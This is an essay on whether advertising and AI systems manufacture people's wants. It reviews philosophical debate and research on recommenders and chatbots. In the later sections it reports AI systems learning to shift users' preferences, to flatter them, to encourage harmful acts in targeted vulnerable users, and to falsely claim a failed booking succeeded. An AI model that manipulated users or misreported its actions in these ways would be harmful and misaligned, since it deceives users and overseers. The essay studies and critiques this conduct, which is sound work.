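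Arrington also thinks that advertisers often deliver what they seem to promise. Revlon, for example, sold a lipstick as an "adventure in paradise". A buyer may have wanted a feeling of adventure rather than an actual trip, and the lipstick may have given her that feeling.

Crisp replies that repeat purchases could equally show that the advertising was very effective. He also thinks many people have a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, so a desire produced in that way conflicts with something else they want. He allows that there can be good reasons for such manipulation, as when an accomplished actor influences an audience through body language they don't notice. The audience is content with this because it is part of what they came for.

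The two philosophers also disagree about how a teacher differs from a brainwasher. Arrington says a brainwasher arranges all the conditions needed to produce a belief, whereas a teacher offers information and the result depends partly on the student's interests. He groups advertisers with teachers because advertisers rely on wishes customers already have, such as for youth or adventure. Crisp replies with the example of an evil genius who has wired electrodes into a man's brain and makes him dance by exploiting his existing desire for power. The genius plainly controls the man, although he did not create the desire. This seems a good reply, since most con artists also exploit desires their victims already had.

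Crisp proposes that a student can accept that her beliefs came from her education and still think them true, while a victim of brainwashing could not keep her beliefs if she accepted the true explanation of them. This resembles Colburn's test for covert influence.

The dispute has little evidence behind it. Crisp and Arrington both cite the hidden ice cream advertisements in a New Jersey cinema, supposedly a real experiment. Aylsworth reports in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that the study was a hoax and that attempts to replicate it have failed. Crisp's claim that people buy hair dye out of an unconscious desire for power is a guess about psychology, and so is Arrington's claim that such advertising rarely overpowers anyone. If most persuasive advertising hardly affects what people want, Crisp's objection would still apply to the attempt to influence them, but it would have less bearing on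 their welfare.

Aylsworth also thinks Crisp's argument rules out too much. In one example, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who succeeds by playing on one of her unconscious fears. He has bypassed her reasoning, but she asked for help and doesn't mind how he gave it. Aylsworth therefore asks whether a person would have resisted the process if she had attended to it, provided that she is minimally rational and not deceiving herself. Samantha would not have resisted. Most manipulative advertising still fails this test, because customers would not consider someone else's profit a good reason to plant a desire in them.

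Aylsworth also describes an objection from the philosopher Richard Lippke, who argues that advertisers promote particular products and also a whole way of life built around consumption. If they succeed, customers will look back on how they came to want a new car and approve. A critic could set a stricter test for autonomy and require people to be open to quite different ways of living. But Anne Cunningham, replying to a demand of this kind, objects that a devout Catholic might then fail to be autonomous too, which brings the dispute back to upbringing.

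### What separates teaching from manufacturing wants?

These arguments suggest five features of good teaching:

- The learner comes to see reasons for valuing what she now wants.
- She can do more than she could before.
- She could find out how the teacher did it without spoiling the result.
- She is free to leave.
- The teacher isn't shaping her for his own gain.

Each of them counts in a teacher's favour, but each has exceptions, and some of the exceptions show what the feature should have been.

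The music student can give a reason for liking a piece, such as the way a melody from the opening returns in a different key. But someone who collects limited-edition trainers may also give detailed reasons, citing differences in stitching and release dates that the manufacturer invented to sell them. A child who comes to like olives because her family often serves them can give no reason except the taste, and that seems enough. Where reasons do matter, it helps if the learner can check them against something the supplier doesn't control. The student, for example, can listen to music his teacher never mentioned or read a critic who thinks the piece is overrated.

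**New abilities.** Gaining skills doesn't guarantee that a new desire is good for someone, since a person who learns poker may gamble away her house. She can also benefit without gaining any skill, as when a friend takes her to a hot spring and she enjoys it. Ability seems to matter most when it lets a person satisfy the new desire by herself. After five years of lessons, a pianist can play without her teacher, whereas the addict in Parfit's example needs his supplier every morning for life.

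Good teaching can depend on a secret for a while, as long as the learner can accept the method once she is able to judge it. For example, a father loses at draughts on purpose so that his six-year-old will get keen on the game. If she found out that afternoon, she would be furious and might stop playing. When he tells her when she is twenty, she laughs, and she still likes draughts. It isn't enough that she still likes the game, because a smoker can also learn exactly how nicotine works and crave a cigarette as much as ever.

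**Being free to leave.** This feature has the most important exception, which is the schooling of young children. A seven-year-old doesn't consent to learning to read, can't judge what reading is worth, and has to attend school whether or not she wants to. Yet few things anyone does for her will benefit her more than teaching her to read. Aylsworth admits that his test doesn't extend to young children, because they probably can't reflect on their desires in the way it requires.

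Teaching a child to read is better justified by the freedom it gives her later than by her approval when she grows up, since a child raised in a closed sect may also come to approve of her upbringing. Being able to read makes it easier for her to leave other parts of her upbringing behind. It gives her access to people who disagree with her teachers, including those who think schools are bad for children, whereas a sect's elders keep their critics away from the children they raise. Even if a child can't be free to leave at seven, her teachers can make her more able to do so at eighteen.

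Formal freedom to leave is also worth less than it appears. A man who has played the same lottery numbers for twenty years is free to stop this week, but he may feel that he can't, because he would dread seeing his numbers drawn after he stopped.

Piano teachers charge for lessons, and a wine merchant may hold tastings to sell wine to people who are glad they came. A parent who trains a daughter to be submissive may do it sincerely for her sake and to his own disadvantage. So whether a teacher gains doesn't show whether the teaching is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the teacher would do better if the learner did worse. A piano teacher paid by the lesson has some reason to keep a pupil dependent on her, while one who gets new pupils through the success of her old ones has a reason to let them outgrow her.

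All five features together still don't settle whether a taste is worth having. A patient, unpaid enthusiast might teach a willing friend to love memorizing number plates. She learns a mnemonic system, sees why he finds rare plates exciting, knows exactly how he won her over, and can stop whenever she likes. He has treated her well, and on Heathwood's view she benefits if the hobby really attracts her. Mill would still want to ask people who know both number plates and music which they prefer.

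## Why AI systems trained on user response gain from changing users

A recommender system or chat assistant can gain from changing its users in ways that don't help them, and its developers can create this incentive without noticing. A system trained to maximise users' ratings can earn higher ones by serving users better or by changing what they like, and training favours whichever is easier. A film service might therefore get a viewer used to the low-budget thrillers it has plenty of instead of finding better films for her.

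### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually model this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training searches for a policy with a high total score over H steps, where H is called the horizon. The reward function stays fixed, so the model does not account for a user whose tastes change.

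Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a second state, θ, for the person. They call it her cognitive state, and it includes whatever affects how she values outcomes, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. An action can now change both s and θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same film might be worth 8 to her in one state and 3 in another.

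This makes "total score" ambiguous, because someone has to decide which version of the person values each step. A recommender gets its clicks and ratings at the time, from the user as she then is. If developers train it to maximise their sum, it maximises

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₂) + …

where θ₀ is the user's cognitive state at the start, θ₁ her state one step later, and so on. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others, but it is the one they think best describes recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time.

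We can say that a system has influenced someone only if we know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the system's policy with inaction, a policy of always doing nothing. The person may still change under inaction, and the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her.

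This definition is broader than preference influence because it also covers changes in belief or mood that affect her ratings. It includes accidental side effects and welcome changes too.

The inaction baseline is hard to apply, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A feed has to show something. Its operator could treat an empty screen, posts in order of time, or the posts with the most votes as inaction, and each would probably leave a user with different tastes after a year. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. A user without this app might also spend her evenings on a competitor's. To judge whether an app gave someone a taste for thrillers, we therefore need to know what she would have watched without it.

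### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his usual self. He values what the system does as follows:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
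|---|---|---|
| His usual self | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

If the system does nothing for H steps, it earns a total reward of 10 × H. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it gets a reward of −100 at the first step, while Bob still objects, and 100 at each step after that.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
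| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, the system gets more reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His objection counts only once, because by the second step he no longer objects. Nadia's wish to play the cello likewise stopped counting toward her total when crosswords replaced it.

A penalty of −100 may be too small if Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. He could make it large enough to outweigh all the years he would spend as one. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could then raise his own figures to protect his new interest, and neither version would have a reason to stop.

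Bob at least comes to value what he gets, but Carroll and colleagues also give numbers for a case in which the person would rather not be influenced, whichever state she is in. To illustrate their numbers, suppose a music app can play a jingle that puts Ines in a good mood by the next evening. In her ordinary mood, she rates an evening 5 without the jingle and 0 with it. In a good mood, she rates it 25 without the jingle and 20 with it. She dislikes the jingle equally in both moods, but her good mood wears off if the app leaves it out. If she starts in her ordinary mood, ten evenings without the jingle earn the app 50 points, while ten evenings with it earn 0 + (9 × 20) = 180.

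The app raises its score by making Ines judge more generously. A hedonist might say that her good mood is worth having anyway, but the score would rise just as much if the jingle made her press higher buttons without improving her mood.

An incentive to change someone doesn't show that the change would be bad for them. Carroll and colleagues describe a case with the same payoffs as Bob's, in which an exercise app can nudge a tired woman to work out. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired but welcomes it once she has some energy.

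### Long horizons and short ones

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when influence of this kind is optimal. It applies to a simplified setting with two cognitive states, a finite number of situations, and actions whose results are certain. The person starts in the first cognitive state and can't return to it once the system moves her to the second. Suppose some policy achieves a higher long-run average score per step after changing her than any policy can achieve without changing her. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the total score will change her.

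The proof relies on the system taking the loss from changing the user only once, while the advantage builds up at every later step. Suppose Bob's conversion were permanent, and he valued each later conspiracy theory at 11, one point more than he used to value being left alone. The totals with and without conversion would be equal after 111 steps, at 1,110 each, and from the 112th step converting him would give the higher total. A larger initial loss or a smaller advantage only delays the point at which influence gives the higher total.

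The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never find. Real people also have far more than two states of mind and can change back.

Training systems to look only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't remove the incentive for kinds of influence that increase response immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a high response today but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards.

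In an invented example, a reader who trusts a site values its ordinary news at 5 and its clickbait at 8. Clickbait destroys her trust, so the next day she values news at 1 and clickbait at 0, but a day of ordinary news restores her trust. A system that maximizes only today's score shows her clickbait whenever she trusts the site, so its scores alternate between 8 and 1, an average of 4.5. A system that makes a new two-day plan each morning always puts ordinary news first, so it shows her ordinary news every day and scores 5 each time. Planning only for today is worse here for both the reader and the site.

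Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could let a system learn strategies that take time, such as building an addictive habit. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

Developers may not know how far ahead their system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That time also depends on what the system recommends next, so the method can have a longer horizon than its one-at-a-time choices suggest. When engineers retrain the predictor on logs from the latest version, its predictions take that version's later recommendations into account. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and stable conditions, repeating this cycle leads to the policy that is best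 for the whole session. Real services don't fully meet those conditions, and their engineers also adjust the results for variety, so it is unclear how close these services come to that policy.

### From Russell's warning to simulated recommenders

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had already argued in a 2019 book that a system built to maximise clicks can do better by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable.

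A year later, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) described the same problem for any system scored on how well it predicts its users. Such a system can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The users can become easier to predict without anyone changing their mind, if the people who are hard to predict stop using the system. Similarly, a service's average satisfaction can rise when its unhappiest customers leave.

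Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than by chance. The system *pursues* the incentive only if it behaves that way. So a service can have an incentive to change its users without ever doing so, either because the training method hides the incentive or because the strategy is too hard to learn.

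Their experiments show how a routine change in training can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting gains half a point on the present turn but loses a full point on the next. Cooperating resembles changing a user because the loss comes first and the gain later. The researchers set the program to consider only the present turn, and with a basic training method it defected, as they intended. They then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and the worst fifth are periodically replaced with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better on later turns and so were duplicated more, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

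Nobody had told the programs to plan ahead. Similarly, a company can end up with a recommender that changes its users even if none of its engineers wanted or thought of this. If changing users helps raise the score, the engineers only need to keep selecting versions that score well.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender. By design, showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users became more likely to return if they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving copies of the program between groups of users so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

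In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a media recommender that used Q-learning, a standard method of estimating by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The recommender learned to increase its reward by shifting the simulated users' content preferences. In 2022, Carroll, Russell and two colleagues used simulated users to try to estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences, so that developers could penalise unwanted shifts.

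In all these studies, researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The results are good evidence that common training methods can find a way to influence users if one exists and is rewarded, but they don't show how easily a recommender can change real people.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) raises the same worry about personal assistants that remember their users. In its mathematical model, an assistant keeps an estimate M of the user's values V and updates it gradually, so M reflects her past values. Using the assistant moves her values by α × (M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. If α is large, the assistant keeps her values close to what they used to be. She also uses it more when M is close to V, so she may keep relying on it even as her values become less suited to her circumstances.

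The pull towards the past is an assumption of this model, and Tomašev and colleagues didn't measure it in real assistants. But it illustrates a case missing from Bob's example, in which a system keeps someone easy to satisfy by preventing a change she would otherwise have gone through. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this is also influence, even though her preferences stay the same.

### Training chatbots on simulated approval

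*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a language model directly on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the researchers retrained the chat model to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

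Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some of the simulated users wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that it had booked the trip, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. Similar effects appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

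In another version of the drugs and violence conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them) didn't detect it either.

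The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, and it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

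Much of this does not involve creating a desire. The man already wanted drugs before he opened the chat, and the political users already had their opinions. Another set of conversations comes closer, because the users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and tended to rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and make users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

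The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the model. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. So the experiments show a model learning to flatter, lie and nudge when this is rewarded almost immediately, but not giving someone a new taste over several months and then benefiting from it.

Williams and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that one model wrote before replying. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model produces its replies. But developers who looked only for an openly stated plan to exploit people would have missed most of this behaviour.

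A milder problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. That May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

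This episode provides better evidence than a simulation does that training on approval can affect an assistant in ways its developers didn't intend. But OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that the update changed what anyone wanted, since most people already enjoy praise.

Carroll and colleagues treat it as an open question whether recommenders in everyday use have learned harmful strategies that work over long periods. A company's logs might show that a viewer watches more thrillers every month, but she might have developed that taste anyway, and the logs don't record what she would have watched without the recommender.

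## What experiments show about AI systems changing what people want

An experiment can provide the comparison that a film service's logs lack. Researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions of a system, or to either use the system or not. The groups should then start with similar tastes and hear about the same new films, so a later difference in their average tastes probably comes from the system.

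To count as a change in what people want, the difference also has to show up away from the system. Suppose one group of viewers gets a home page full of thrillers and another gets the usual mix. Thrillers make up 60% of what the first group watches and 30% of what the second does. Much of that gap may arise because the first group had little else to click on, and clicks recorded while the pages differ can't show how much. If the service then gives everyone the usual mix for a month and the figures become 33% and 30%, the thriller page has changed people's taste by about 3 percentage points, not 30.

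Most effects researchers have found are small. Researchers often report them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in a study differ from one another. If a system raises the average score by 0.2 standard deviations, a random person who used it will score higher than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the system had no effect.

### Political opinions and podcasts

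In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, partisan video recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). The experiments tested the common worry that video sites make their users' politics more extreme by recommending ever more partisan videos. The researchers built a site that looks like YouTube and controlled its recommendations, so that some people got more partisan suggestions than others. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views.

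This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but 23 minutes is not long to change someone's politics. A small effect would also have been hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each group, and for a difference of 0.05 they need about 6,300. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier working paper on the project, acknowledged practical limits to the effects academic experiments can detect. An effect of 0.05 from one session would matter if it added up over a year of watching, but it might also wear off overnight.

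*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify that checked whether changes in listening lasted. Personalized podcast recommendations on the app's home screen had large effects on listening during the experiment, but these shrank quickly once it ended, and some disappeared entirely. There was also no sign that a short period of personalized recommendations changed what users later looked for by themselves.

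Spotify briefly removed the podcast shelf after the experiment and then varied how prominently it displayed podcasts, so people who had acquired a mild taste for them may have had fewer chances to indulge it. But if those changes applied to everyone, a strong new taste should still have shown up as a difference between the groups. The result looks much like the thriller example, with a large effect on what people played and little lasting effect on what they wanted.

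### Four weeks with a chatbot that acts like a friend

People can want something more even as they enjoy it less, as can happen to a gambler playing slot machines. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots that act like friends have a milder version of this effect.

Researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal activity as it generated replies. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and express personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant was randomly assigned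 one of five friendliness settings and told to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British government policy, also chosen at random. Half of the participants, again at random, got a model with memory of earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm models and grown used to the cold ones.

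To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Averaged over the month, people with a warm model scored about 6 points higher on this question. Their sadness also grew faster, although it rose in every group. At the end of the month, they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future than people with a cold model, after adjusting for how keen they had been at the start.

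Of the chatbot trials described here, this one comes closest to showing a created desire. But it compares warm models with cold ones and has no randomly assigned group that went without a chatbot for the month, so part of the difference could come from cold models putting people off. Sadness also increased mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness about having no more conversations is different from sadness that one conversation is over, and people can feel it without any unhealthy craving.

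We also can't tell from the trial how long the new interest in AI companionship lasts, because the researchers asked about it just as the month of conversations ended. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later. Those who had talked to a warm model were not detectably more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. A single conversation therefore doesn't seem to create a lasting desire for AI companionship, though twenty conversations still might.

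Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% chose to. People with warm models were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study. After twenty conversations, some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment.

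#### How often wanting and liking came apart

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own wanting and liking rose or fell over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and they treat this as showing signs of dependency. The figure is easy to overinterpret. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The actual 23% is lower, so wanting and liking still tended to move together.

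The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed rising wanting and falling liking. For warm models combined with emotional conversations, the figure was one in every 11. The evidence for the first figure is fairly weak. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a test that also allowed for a decrease would have put the result right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

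Attachment was highest with moderately warm models, and the warmest models put some people off. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

Using a warm model for a month instead of a cold one had no detectable effect on people's emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This null result is more informative than the one about partisan videos, because the narrow interval makes anything but a tiny average effect unlikely. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also indistinguishable from zero. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

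### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

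The first version of the paper reported several small differences between these groups. For example, people who used the expressive voice seemed less dependent than people who used text. But the analysis held daily use constant, and people with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who used text. If an expressive voice leads people to use ChatGPT more, and using it more makes them dependent, holding use constant hides part of the harm. In the revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

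The researchers did find that people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. This doesn't show whether the chatbot was responsible, because a man whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to a chatbot more. *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports that Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is also unclear whether chatbot use caused the small average changes in loneliness and socializing over the month.

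The two trials are more consistent than they seem. Kirk and colleagues compared very warm models with very cold ones, whereas all of Fang and colleagues' participants used ordinary versions of ChatGPT. The first design is better at showing that friendliness can make a difference. The second suggests that the differences between ordinary versions may be too small to matter much within a month. Participants in the second trial also had little dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

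### Agreeable assistants and what people expect from each other

A chatbot could also change what people want from their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) first asked 228 Americans what kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but they wanted practical advice about equally from both.

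The researchers then built a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which agreed with users and supported their views, and a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions, then thought about raising the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. People who had used the sycophantic version expected that it would take more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

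A longer trial followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal decisions, many of them questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People are usually more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale among those who used a sycophantic chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

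If that second effect is real, it is the opposite of contentment caused by deprivation. In Sen's examples, people expect little because they have had little, whereas here people may have become harder to please because a chatbot gave them so much understanding for so little effort. The researchers considered another explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were complaining about. But in an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more.

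People who used the sycophantic version and those who used the neutral one spent about the same amount of time with others and felt about equally well understood by them. Users of the sycophantic version were no less humble about their opinions and didn't rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. So the trial provides some evidence that they judged their social lives more harshly, but none that they withdrew from other people.

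The trial included people who used no chatbot, but they answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured social satisfaction and advice-seeking every week. On these questions, the researchers therefore compared the sycophantic version only with the neutral one. We can't tell whether the sycophantic version made people less satisfied with their friends than they would have been without a chatbot, or whether the neutral version made them more satisfied.

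It is also unclear whether people feel more or less understood by chatbots over time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly better understood over three weeks, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that this feeling declined over four. The two trials used different models and asked different questions, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

#### A single conversation about a quarrel

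A single conversation with an agreeable assistant can affect what someone wants to do about a relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. Half got a model that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. On a 7-point scale, people with the endorsing model were about 1 point more convinced that they had been in the right, about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and about 0.6 points more inclined to return to the model with similar questions.

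This is probably more a change of belief than of desire. A man who becomes convinced that he did nothing wrong has less reason to apologize, even if he cares about his friend as much as before. The size of the effect also depends on the disapproving model, which may have made some people more apologetic than they would have been without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison.

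In another of their experiments, people read replies to an imagined quarrel. When told that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person, they trusted it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling an assistant as artificial therefore may not protect people from its flattery. The label doesn't reveal that a reply is flattering, and participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

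People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), some young adults who had had romantic relationships with chatbots said the experience had helped them communicate and work out what they wanted from a future partner. Others said it had left them with unrealistic expectations or less motivation to pursue intimacy with people. These accounts are useful for deciding what to measure, but without a comparison group they can't establish that the chatbots caused the changes. People who are already tired of dating may be more likely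 to try an AI partner.

### Social media habits and a test for chatbots

An earlier experiment on social media provides a benchmark for measuring habit. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered people money to use social media less for a limited time, then checked whether they still used it less after the payments stopped. People who use an app only for what it offers at that moment should go straight back to their old level, but if past use makes them want it more, they should still be using it less after a temporary break. Use did stay lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

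Allcott and colleagues also let people set limits on their own future screen time. This option reduced use substantially, even though people who are happy with their phone use have little reason to set limits. By fitting an economic model to these results, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on people's behavior. According to The Hamilton Project (2026), the experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, so the results come from older versions of these apps.

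The experiment is a better guide to what people want than a log of their time, which would show the same two hours of use whether a person endorsed all of it or regretted half. The experiment also meets the requirement that a change should last after the researchers stop intervening, which most of the chatbot trials don't test.

Chatbot trials that set how often people must talk are a poor measure of habit. Kirk and colleagues paid people to complete a schedule of conversations, so completing it shows little about how much they wanted to talk. The OpenAI and MIT trial required five minutes of ChatGPT use a day but allowed more. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and this hardly changed over the month. This is evidence against ChatGPT quickly producing a growing habit in most people, although most participants may have wanted to do only the minimum for an assigned task. A closer test would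 be to pay regular users of a companion app to stop for a few weeks, then measure how many came back and for how long.

### What these trials could have missed

None of the chatbot trials lasted longer than four weeks. People spend years with a recommender or an assistant, and we can't estimate the effect of a year by multiplying the effect of a month by twelve. The novelty of a warm chatbot wore off within twenty sessions, and other effects may fade too. But a person's circumstances can also change slowly. If she calls her friends a little less often each month, they may eventually stop calling her, and by then she would have more reason to want a chatbot.

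Researchers also mostly had to rely on self-reports. After a month with a friendly chatbot, someone might report sadness because saying so seems kind. A person who is losing interest in her friends might not notice, or might not want to admit it. Choices people make outside the study, such as whether they download a companion app without being paid to use one, would be stronger evidence.

Paid volunteers are not typical of the people most likely to be affected. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. If a warm chatbot caused severe dependence in one user in a thousand, we would expect only one case in a trial that gave it to a thousand people, and the average would hardly change. Studying heavy users of companion apps would find more cases, but we wouldn't know what those people were like before they started. Ibrahim and colleagues did check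 whether sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties more strongly, and found no sign that it did.

These trials also used models that their developers have since replaced, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they behaved like someone seeking a relationship, and the scores rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the setting that produced the most attachment. Newer models might therefore affect people more than the models in common use at the time of the trials did, or less if developers have made them less flattering.

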